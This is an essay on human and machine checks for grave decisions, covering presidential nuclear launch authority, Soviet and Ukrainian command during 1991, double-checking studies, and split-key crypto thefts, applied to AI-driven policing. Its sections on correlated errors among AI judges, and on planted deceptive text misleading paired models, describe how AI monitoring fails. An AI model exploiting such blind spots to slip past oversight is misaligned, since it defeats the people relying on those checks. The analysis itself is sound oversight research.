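Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war. He thinks a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be legally proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. Someone would have to show that the strike would save those lives, but only to military officers and the government's own lawyers. A court could examine the argument only afterwards.

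### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, a decorated veteran of the air rescue service in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base to join a Minuteman crew. He asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president." Richard Nixon was then facing the Watergate scandal, though the question applied to any president. The Air Force removed Hering from the course. It later told a board of inquiry that the officer carrying out a launch order did not need to know whether it was lawful. Hering replied, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being." The Air Force discharged him in 1975 for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

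General Russell Dougherty, who led Strategic Air Command when Hering was discharged, maintained that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the key. Hering, who had assumed that there were checks on the president, denied this. He said he would have obeyed, but with a troubled conscience unless someone told him what those checks were.

The Air Force reasonably held that launch crews should not judge the president's state of mind. With a hundred Minuteman launch centres, a deterrent that depended on each crew's opinion would have been unreliable and perhaps no safer. But someone with more information still needed to make that judgement, and nobody had that responsibility.

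Police officers who receive a list of suspects from an AI system would be in much the same position as Hering. They could check that the list came from headquarters, but would rarely know enough to tell whether headquarters had a good reason for it.

### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

James Schlesinger, Nixon's last defense secretary, reportedly tried to make himself a check on the president's orders. In one version of the story, he told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1974 not to carry out the president's military orders without first checking with Schlesinger. In another, he told commanders to check any nuclear order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. The law professor Jack Goldsmith gives both versions in his Executive Functions essay *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* and notes that the historical record remains contested. Blair goes further, describing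 a "cabal" that included Kissinger, Schlesinger and Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff.

General Mark Milley chaired the Joint Chiefs in January 2021, when a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. He told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from the president, and he assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack. When the episode became public that September, critics questioned his right to involve himself. Milley told Congress that by law he was not in the chain of command, but that presidential and Defense Department directives put him in a "chain of communication" so that he could keep the president fully informed.

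That is a fair defence of the instruction, since normal procedure already put him on the call, but it also shows how little the call could have achieved. Milley could have advised against a strike and slowed it down with questions, but no officer would have been legally required to wait for his agreement. Schlesinger had no such authority either. There is no good evidence that Nixon or Trump gave a nuclear order during these months, so nobody found out whether officers further down would have obeyed the president or the adviser.

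Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) treats January 2021 as a crisis of nuclear command in its own right, and criticizes Congress for having done nothing about it more than a year later. Many people were glad that General Mark Milley was there. But a general who can quietly block a nuclear strike might also block an order to end a war, and voters could not easily find out.

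### Proposals for a second signature

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed a legal rule to replace this sort of improvisation. Before a nuclear first strike, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Betts and Waxman wanted to keep officers from obeying a reckless order, and also from refusing a justified one because they doubted it. They also hoped the extra confirmation would catch a false order from a hacker or from the aide who carries the president's launch equipment.

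A bill from Representative Scott Peters would bar federal spending on a nuclear first strike unless the defense secretary had certified to congressional leaders, within the previous seven days, that the president's decision was valid and legal. Congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's exceptions. A bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress itself to approve a first strike. According to the bill text from the Office of Sen. Edward Markey (2025), first use without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution.

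| Proposal | Whose agreement a first strike would need | Main exceptions | Who can remove the key-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general, or people they designate | Enemy attack | The president |
| Peters's bill | Defense secretary | Declared war; a nuclear attack on the United States or a listed ally; warning of an incoming missile | The president |
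| Markey and Lieu's bill | Congress | Retaliation for a nuclear attack | Voters |

Nixon had already shown how quickly a president can find an official willing to carry out an order. On October 20, 1973, he ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third-ranking official in the Justice Department carried out the order the same evening. A president who wanted a certificate for a nuclear strike could likewise go from one official to the next until one agreed.

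Even so, a certificate would put an officer's refusal to launch "on firm legal footing", as Betts and Waxman wanted, which Milley's phone call could not do. An officer at the command centre may struggle to judge whether a strike is lawful but can easily see that a required signature is missing, and would be obeying the law by waiting for it. Before launching, the president would also have to dismiss any senior officials who refused to sign, which might alert others in the government.

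The Federation of American Scientists objects that officials would argue over whether an enemy attack was under way, and that the delay might weaken deterrence or confuse the chain of command. It also thinks it undemocratic to let unelected officials veto an elected president's decision. The second objection is somewhat weaker because the president could replace those officials, so they could delay a strike, and perhaps embarrass the president, but could hardly veto the decision.

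Congress is the only key-holder in these proposals that the president cannot dismiss, but it is slow, and presidents have often used force without its approval. If the country were already at war, a law requiring a vote before nuclear use might conflict with the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The courts have never settled that question.

### The case for one decision-maker

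Supporters of sole authority usually begin with the lack of time. In an interview with Jacobson (2018, *Q&A*), Blair, who wanted to change the system, estimated that a president would have roughly six minutes to respond to an apparent attack. Advisers can also be hard to reach. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that during exercises and real missile alerts, key advisers often failed to join emergency conferences in time, and sometimes none did. If the law had required their consent, an enemy might have been able to prevent retaliation by cutting off a few people's phones.

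A single decision-maker also makes it clear whose order counts. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) cites Alexander Hamilton's argument in *Federalist No. 74* that directing a war calls for power in "a single hand", and it values sole authority as a form of civilian control over the military. Another argument for sole authority is deterrence. At a discussion reported by CSIS, a Washington research institute, participants worried that dual-key arrangements for the president would add complexity and uncertainty, making threats to enemies and promises to allies less credible. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, credits the existing system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years.

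The shortage of time is a strong argument for letting one person order retaliation, but a weak one for a first strike, because the president chooses when to strike first. This is why Peters, like Betts and Waxman, exempts a response to an attack. The argument about deterrence is harder to answer. An ally that fears invasion by a larger neighbour may want the neighbour to worry about American first use, and every extra approval required makes first use a little less likely, though nobody can measure by how much. But an attacker who counted on the defense secretary to refuse would be taking a very large risk.

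Little of this case applies to AI enforcement. Arrests are rarely so urgent, and a government does not need to convince a foreign enemy that one person can order mass arrests.

### Congress and the Iran war

The American war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, made these arguments more urgent. In March, Goldsmith wrote in Executive Functions that neither law nor subordinates were likely to restrain Trump, partly because government lawyers had accepted the White House's version of the facts when they approved strikes on boats it linked to drug cartels. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) called on military and civilian leaders to recognise the increased nuclear risk.

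An unconfirmed story spread in April that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had blocked Trump from using the nuclear codes. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, found no credible report of this, and the retired CIA analyst who had popularised the story acknowledged he could not confirm it. The White House also denied it, according to IBTimes UK's *White House Denies Claim Trump Sought Access To Nuclear Codes* (2026). The chairman has no power to block the codes' use, since they stay with the president or a nearby aide and the president needs no general's permission to use them.

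Peters (2026), in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, argued for his bill again that month. He accepted that critics made valid points in saying that it tied the president's hands and that its exceptions weakened it. Congress had not declared war on Iran, so the bill would have covered a first strike there. But Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, observed that few members had signed on to such legislation and that it seemed unlikely to advance. BillTrack50 (2025) lists no action on Markey's bill after it went to committee on the day he introduced it in January 2025.

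In June 2026 the House voted 215 to 208, and the Senate 50 to 48, to order American troops out of the war. The resolution did not have the force of law, and the war went on (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026, *Hold Fast*). On November 1, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that more than 200 organisations were asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack.

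The June votes show that an objection can have little effect once an operation is under way. The president already had the forces and did not need another vote to keep using them. If the operation had needed renewal every month, like a machine that stops without a recent signature, its opponents could have ended it by withholding their votes.

### Three briefcases in August 1991

On August 18, 1991, Soviet hardliners confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house at Foros in Crimea and cut his communications. They wanted to stop him from signing a treaty that would have shifted power from Moscow to the Soviet republics. Three briefcases linked the leadership to the nuclear forces. Gorbachev had one. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister and one of the plotters, had another, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had the third.

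The officers who looked after Gorbachev's briefcase were in a guest house about 100 metres from his rooms. According to *Did Gorbachev control the nuclear button*, they flew to Moscow with it on the evening of August 19, and it was useless because its magnetic memory had been erased. In Time's *Where Was the Black Box?*, a member of the delegation that brought Gorbachev home says the men who arrested him seized the briefcase. Time concluded that the plotters had the release codes for 76 hours. In both versions, Gorbachev lost control of the briefcase as soon as he was detained.

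It is still disputed whether anyone needed Gorbachev's key. *Did Gorbachev control the nuclear button* argues that the control system could not work without the president's codes. If so, the coup left the Soviet Union unable to launch its missiles in the normal way. *Nuclear Codes and the Coup* describes a system that electronically combined codes from the president and the defence minister into a 12-digit number for the missile forces. On this account, the plotters could have sent a valid order, because Yazov had his own code and they controlled Gorbachev's. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) also believed that the plotters had all the codes.

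The public prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, reached a more alarming conclusion after his investigators interviewed army officers. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* reports that he found a launch had never required the political leader's approval, and that top generals of the army and the KGB, the security service, controlled the nuclear forces. The General Staff had barely reacted when Gorbachev disappeared from the network.

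Stepankov's version is probably closest to the truth, since he could question the people who ran the system. A 1996 CIA report on Russia's arsenal also supports it. According to the press account of the report reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1996), political leaders probably could not launch without the General Staff's cooperation, and probably could not stop the General Staff from launching on its own. The briefcase let a president take part in the decision, but the generals apparently could have launched without him.

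Moiseyev later claimed to have changed the codes during the coup. If he did, the change may have kept the plotters from using them, but it would also mean that one general could cancel the other key-holders' codes whenever he chose.

Restraint seems to have come from some of the commanders rather than from the briefcases. The heads of the Air Force, the Navy and the Strategic Rocket Forces reportedly agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the Air Force commander, certainly opposed the coup, and Gorbachev made him defence minister after it failed. The evidence for a pact is mostly the commanders' own later testimony, and they had good reason to present themselves as loyal. Any pact also went untested, since the plotters are not known to have sought a launch. As in South Korea in 2024, any restraint came from people who controlled forces and doubted the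 legitimacy of the person giving orders.

The greater danger may have been a mistaken response to a false alarm. During the coup, a Soviet intelligence station in Cuba wrongly reported that American nuclear forces had gone to their highest state of readiness. The generals who received such reports would have had to decide what to do while the president was a prisoner and the defence minister was helping to overthrow him. On September 2 the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev in Moscow about control of the weapons during the coup, and according to the National Security Archive (2021), Nunn was not reassured.

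### Ukraine's missiles and Russia's codes

Kramer (1991), in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, recorded another Western fear after the coup, that people in the outlying republics might seize the weapons based there. By the end of the year those republics were independent states. Heritage Foundation's *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?* had counted 16 fields of fixed long-range missiles, including 12 in Russia and two in Ukraine. Ukraine inherited 176 long-range missiles, several dozen bombers and about 1,900 strategic warheads, the world's third-largest arsenal.

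In Minsk on December 30, 1991, members of the new Commonwealth of Independent States agreed that, until the nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were gone, the Russian president would decide on nuclear use "in agreement with" the leaders of those three countries and after consulting the other members. In law, this was close to a 4-of-4 threshold scheme for starting a nuclear war, and none of the four leaders could dismiss another. The agreement covered what had been a superpower's arsenal, whereas the dual-key system for Thor missiles in Britain had given the British and American governments each a veto over only a few dozen weapons.

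The launch equipment did not enforce the agreement. Gorbachev had handed his briefcase to Boris Yeltsin on December 25. *Do the Russians Know Where Their Nuclear Weapons Are?* (Lunev, 1995) says this made Yeltsin the "sole owner" of the strategic arsenal. Shaposhnikov, who now commanded the Commonwealth's joint forces from Moscow, kept another briefcase. Leonid Kravchuk, Ukraine's president, reportedly received a special telephone line on which Yeltsin could ask for his agreement, but he had no code to withhold, so Moscow could have sent the launch order without calling him.

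Ukrainian officials therefore looked for a technical veto, a device that would block launches from their territory without letting Ukraine start one. Kravchuk sometimes spoke as though he could already block a launch. Outside specialists doubted it, and there is no public proof that such a device ever worked. Ukraine also had a cruder veto, because its troops surrounded the silos and many of the missile officers had sworn loyalty to Kyiv. With enough warning they could have cut cables or disabled missiles, but a real launch order would probably have come without warning.

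Gaining the power to launch would have been much harder. Ukraine would have had to replace or bypass the coded controls, retarget the missiles and learn to maintain the warheads, which Russian specialists serviced. The effort had some chance of success because Ukrainian engineers had designed some of the missiles. Estimates at the time often put the work at 12 to 18 months. Nobody tested these estimates, and they probably reflected the technical difficulty more than the political obstacles, since Russia and the United States would very likely have noticed the attempt and tried to stop it.

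Possession of nuclear weapons gave Ukraine something to bargain with. In March 1992 Kravchuk suspended the transfer of short-range weapons to Russia for several weeks, saying he wanted assurance that Russia would destroy them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up its strategic warheads in return for reactor fuel and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. The last warheads left in June 1996. Ukraine still had the written assurances but no longer had the warheads when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

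Ukraine's legal right of consent entitled it to be consulted by phone, and possession of the nuclear weapons let it demand something in return for giving them up, but only Russia, which held the codes, could use them immediately. A court with a legal veto over a police AI system, but no technical means of enforcing it, would be in the same position as Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk. The police, however, would be much better able than Ukraine's army to get around a technical control, since engineers who had the model weights might need only days to remove an approval step.

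### The bombs at Incirlik

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. About 50 American B61 nuclear bombs were reportedly in underground vaults at Incirlik, a shared US-Turkish air base in southern Turkey, though the US government does not confirm where it keeps such weapons. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the plotters' fighters. After the coup failed, the Turkish authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van. They also temporarily closed the airspace and cut off outside electricity to the base for about a week, so the Americans relied on generators.

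There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs. A thief would have had to overcome American guards, open a vault and defeat a permissive action link. The Americans controlled the vaults and the codes, but Turkey controlled the gates, the power supply and the airspace. While it was closed, the Americans could not have flown the bombs out without Turkish permission. A hostile government could have kept the weapons on the base as leverage for some time, even though it could not have used them.

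The locks were better suited to this crisis than to any of the others. Neither Turkey's government nor the officers trying to overthrow it had the codes or could appoint someone new to hold them, because the codes belonged to another state. The outcome of the coup therefore made no difference to who could arm the bombs. After a coup in Washington, by contrast, the officers with the codes would take orders from whomever they accepted as president.

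## Experiments on whether a second checker catches errors

Nobody in Turkey could put pressure on the people who held the codes for the bombs at Incirlik. Most second checkers are much closer to the person they check, and tend to have the same employer and read the same documents, yet a two-person rule treats them as independent. No published trial seems to have tested a second key-holder in a police AI system. Measurements in hospitals, aviation psychology and computer science usually show that a second check adds less than it would if mistakes were independent.

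### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses in a simulated case with planted errors, with each pair using either a single check or a double check. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught the harder error, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. Double-checking pairs also caught an easier error, a wrong vial, more often, according to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. But two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the harder error, and with so few pairs, chance could explain part of the difference.

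*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. It found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors or harm. PSQH replied that both good studies that measured effectiveness favoured double-checking, and that hospitals should keep using it selectively. These positions are compatible, since a shortage of good studies doesn't show that double-checking fails.

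*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a later, much larger study on real wards, in which Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 children at an Australian hospital. The hospital required an independent check for nearly 70% of the doses, and its policy told nurses not to share details that might influence the second checker. Nurses checked independently in 1% of these cases. In 93%, they shared information with the second checker, such as the name of the drug.

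Where the hospital required double-checking, observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one, including small departures from hospital policy. This is good evidence that ordinary double-checking added little at that hospital, but it is almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were so few. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, they made fewer errors, perhaps because they asked for help when they were unsure.

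The same group tested independent checks directly in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026). 82 nurses gave simulated medicines, with 640 opportunities to detect an error. Each nurse used both single-checking and independent double-checking, in random order. The last column below shows what two checks would catch if they were fully independent and every error were equally hard to spot.

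| Nurses | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double check | Expected from two fully independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Overall, adding a second nurse provided about half the benefit expected if the two nurses' errors were independent. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because an error that is hard for one nurse to see is probably hard for another. But the less experienced nurses did no better with a partner, and their small decline could be due to chance. They detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when sharing responsibility for a task.

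Pressure makes checks worse. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors that a double check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step but missed the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, the typical participant completed one of the seven items on the double-check list.

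*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* points out that a hospital's paperwork may show a completed double check whether the nurses worked separately or one simply agreed with the other. An AI enforcement system that logged two approvals for every search would have the same problem.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks for so many medicines. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that ended mandatory checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. In a randomised trial with 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, however, systematic cross-checking between doctors cut adverse events by 40%, according to AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments*. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*,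 note that most of the reduction was in near misses. Emergency patients often see only one doctor, so the second doctor may have helped by bringing a fresh judgement.

### Two pilots and a wrong instruction

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied what happens when the first opinion comes from a machine. In experiments she reported to NASA in *Automation*, students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, tracking a target and watching gauges and a map. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

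Her first experiment had 80 students, all working alone. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students who worked without one missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

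Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews, in a study published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The second person made no significant difference. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people had each independently missed unannounced events at that rate, a crew would have missed an average of about 0.6 of the six.

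The participants were students, and the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so a well-trained crew might do better. A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center used real pilots and found the same kinds of error. But all its pilots flew in pairs, so it can't show whether a lone pilot would have done worse.

A third experiment helps explain the errors. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to a failure in the other, and told them how reliable each source was. On average, the students chose whichever source was more reliable and showed no preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they hadn't looked at the gauges. An official with an AI recommendation on the screen may likewise be able to judge the underlying evidence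 but never open it.

### Officials reviewing an algorithm

Results from studies of real officials are more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. In the earlier experiments, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants were not, possibly because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system had just made them more alert.

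Judges often override algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a trial of a risk tool in which judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes several studies that found frequent overrides. But overrides can be mistakes. One sentencing study found that a defendant's race helped predict when judges would depart from the tool, with longer sentences for Black defendants. In another study, only some judges outperformed the algorithm.

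Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores* that child welfare workers rarely changed a decision to match a risk score. The workers thought the algorithm relied too much on historical data and had too little information about the family's situation. In a field experiment described in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) found that employment caseworkers did respond to predictions of how long people would be out of work, but not in the way their agencies intended.

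*Better Together?* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. In this field experiment, hundreds of social workers used an algorithm as they made decisions, and their oversight made the decisions more efficient and more equitable. Human reviewers seem most useful when they have information about a case that the algorithm lacks. For example, someone who knows that a family moved out last month could prevent an immigration raid on the wrong house, but an officer who sees only a confidence score for the address has nothing to add.

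### When different models make the same mistake

An agency could try to avoid human weaknesses by having one AI model check another. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them.

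*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a group of judges is worth, given this similarity. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical. A standard formula divides the number of judges by one plus the correlation times the number of other judges, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

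When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people on the same kinds of task were worth between four and six independent votes. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and some of the other judges, but if Kim and Goel are right about capability, the replacements may be no more independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts amounted to about 2.6 independent votes.

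Correlated errors can make a two-key system accept false claims much more often. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim as p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each checker's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Using one method, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 within model families. With a 5% error rate, this gives 0.0025 + 0.36 × 0.0475, or about 2%, compared with 0.25% if the errors were independent. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would still give 1.5%, six times the independent rate.

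Pairing models from different families barely helped in tests. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. An agency would probably gain more from choosing two accurate models than from choosing models from different families.

It would also need to test the particular pair on its own task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in Kohli's main test, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of all 36 pairs, with a correlation of 0.60. The model versions and tasks differed, so both results may be right.

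Partly independent checkers can still be useful. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases and found 429 cases in which at least two programs failed, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. But when three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios made no errors.

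In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among the programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and by less than 30% as much when one model wrote all the programs.

### Two readers of one summary

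An AI summary can mislead all the officials who read it, through what it omits as well as what it invents. If it omits that a suspect sold his phone a month before a bombing, a second official might notice a mistake in the first one's reasoning but could not discover the omission without opening the file. A summary can affect more checks than the nurse who tells one colleague which drug to expect, because everyone who handles the case may rely on it.

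Two copies of one model are likely to fail together because they have the same weights and will usually process the same file in much the same way. A deceptive sentence planted in the file will probably mislead both. Changing the instructions may not help much. Kohli reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the possible answers, but the nine judges were still worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9.

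*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that two organisations can have the separate staff, management and money that an engineering standard for independent review requires and still share blind spots because they license the same model. If a police force and the court that reviews its warrants both rely on one supplier's model, a flaw in it could make both fail (a common-cause failure).

### Making the second check more independent

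The simplest improvement is to give the second checker different information. One official could read the AI's summary while the other works from the original records or speaks to someone who knows the suspect. Each could also record a decision before seeing the other's or the AI's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. There is less direct evidence for hiding the first checker's opinion from the second. The 2026 nursing trial compared separate checks by two nurses with a check by one, but did not include pairs who conferred, so it can't show how much of the gain came from keeping the nurses apart.

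Instructions help more when they name the thing to check. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes a simulation in which second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. By contrast, Skitka's students did no better when the screen added the word "Verify" to each instruction. Training them about the specific mistakes people make with automation reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed.

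Independent checks also added about five minutes to each set of medicines in the nursing trial, and nurses said the checks were not feasible on a busy ward. A separate check of everyone the Xinjiang platform listed would have taken about 36 people working eight-hour days at five minutes a name, or around 435 at an hour a name. A large security service could staff either, so the number of names alone is a weak reason for approving people in bulk.

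It is hard to make people accountable for the errors they miss. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling some airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when working in a group, suggests measuring each checker separately. An auditor could occasionally add a case known to be false to the queue and record who approved it, which would also reveal pairs who always agree.

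### Spotting an error and refusing an order

Apart from purely conceptual work, most research on human oversight of AI relies on artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The simulations described above are also limited as evidence about the separation of powers, because the researchers planted errors that everyone involved would want to correct. A nurse who notices a wrong dose is helping a colleague who also wanted the right one, but an official who notices an unlawful arrest order has to tell a superior who wants the arrest.

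*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists authority among the conditions for real oversight, meaning that reviewers can override the system without harming their careers. None of the trials of paired checkers tested what happens when reviewers lack that authority. We can't use a high detection rate to predict how many officials would refuse an abusive order, because refusing also takes courage and some protection from punishment. For example, the Air Force discharged Major Hering after he noticed a real gap in the procedure for launching nuclear missiles.

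Better checking could make an abusive campaign more effective. Local officers in Xinjiang found errors in the platform's lists, and correcting those errors would have helped the police find the people they meant to detain.

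## Split keys in finance, elections and internet infrastructure

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges divide approval among several people every working day, and their large failures usually become public. Those failures include attacks and mistakes that went through with every required approval, which are largely missing from the nuclear record. Evidence of long-term success is rarer, but the managers of the key that secures the internet's directory of names have kept it working for 16 years despite a jammed safe and a pandemic.

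### One company behind five of nine keys

Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game Axie Infinity, created Ronin, a blockchain (a shared ledger of transactions) for the game's players. Ronin relied on validators, computers that check transactions and hold signing keys. In 2022 players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which paid out when five of nine validators signed. Sky Mavis ran four of them, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), so someone who took over the whole company should still have needed a signature from an outsider.

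In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users and asked for help from Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another validator. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission. On March 23, 2022, hackers who had deceived a Sky Mavis employee used the company's four keys and obtained the fifth signature through the old permission. They took about $615 million, according to Fortune (2025). The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation based in North Korea.

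*Back to Building*, Ronin's account of what went wrong, says that Sky Mavis had no proper way of tracking large withdrawals. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days after it happened, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

The bridge followed its rule and paid out only after receiving five valid signatures. But although there were still nine keys, an attacker had to compromise only one organisation instead of two. To detect this, an auditor would have had to check who could use each key, not just count them. A court could lose its independence in the same way if it let the police run its approval software during a busy month and nobody later withdrew their access.

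Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine, replaced its own validators and began recruiting more, aiming for 21 and eventually more than 100. It also planned to have a person approve very large withdrawals. Under the new threshold, the hackers would have needed three more signatures than the five they had. But the company had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network, and such delays are more disruptive when the threshold is higher. If each validator were unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, an 8-of-9 bridge would be unable to approve transactions about 7% of the time, compared with 0.003% for a 5-of-9 bridge. Recruiting more validators makes collusion harder only if different organisations run them.

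### Three executives and a false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its customers' money in a wallet that needed signatures from three of six people. All six were presumably Bybit staff, according to Curvegrid (2025). On February 21, 2025, the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Hackers had already broken into the systems of Safe, which supplied the software Bybit used to prepare and display transactions, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack*. The executives' signatures actually approved a different transaction, which gave the hackers control of the wallet. They emptied it of about $1.46 billion within a few minutes, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI again blamed North Korea.

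The Ronin hackers used other people's keys, whereas at Bybit the authorized signers used their own keys to approve a transaction that their screens did not show. Requiring all six signatures would probably not have helped, because the other three signers would have looked at the same false display. This was a common-cause failure that came from the shared supplier.

A threshold scheme shows that enough key-holders signed a particular piece of data, but not that they understood it. Few of them can read the data directly, so most rely on software to translate it, and whoever controls that software can mislead them about what they are approving. Signers therefore need a trustworthy view of what they sign.

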